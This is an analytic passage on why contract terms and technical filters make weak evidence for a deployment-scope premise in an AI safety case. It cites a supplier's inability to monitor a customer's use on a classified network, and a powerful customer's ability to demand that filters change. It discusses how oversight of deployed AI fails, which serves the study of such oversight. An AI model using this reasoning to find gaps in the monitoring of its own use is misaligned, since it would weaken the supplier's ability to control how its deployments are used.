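The contract terms were weak evidence for a scope premise even before the dispute. A supplier often can't see what a customer does on a classified network, so it can't sample sessions to estimate a leak rate or notice when use leaves the stated scope. It would have to rely on the customer to report the customer's own breach. Anthropic's last means of enforcement was to give up the customer, and it was large enough to survive the loss. A small company with one big government contract might have accepted the new terms, and its safety case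 would then have cited a limit that no longer existed.

Technical controls are harder to ignore than a contract clause, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can block requests or cut off access. But a customer with enough power to demand changes to the contract can also demand changes to the filter. The small pharmacy chain, by contrast, has less power than its supplier. The supplier could close the chain's account in an afternoon and lose little income, but because the account matters so little to it, it may never check what the chain's assistant tells customers.
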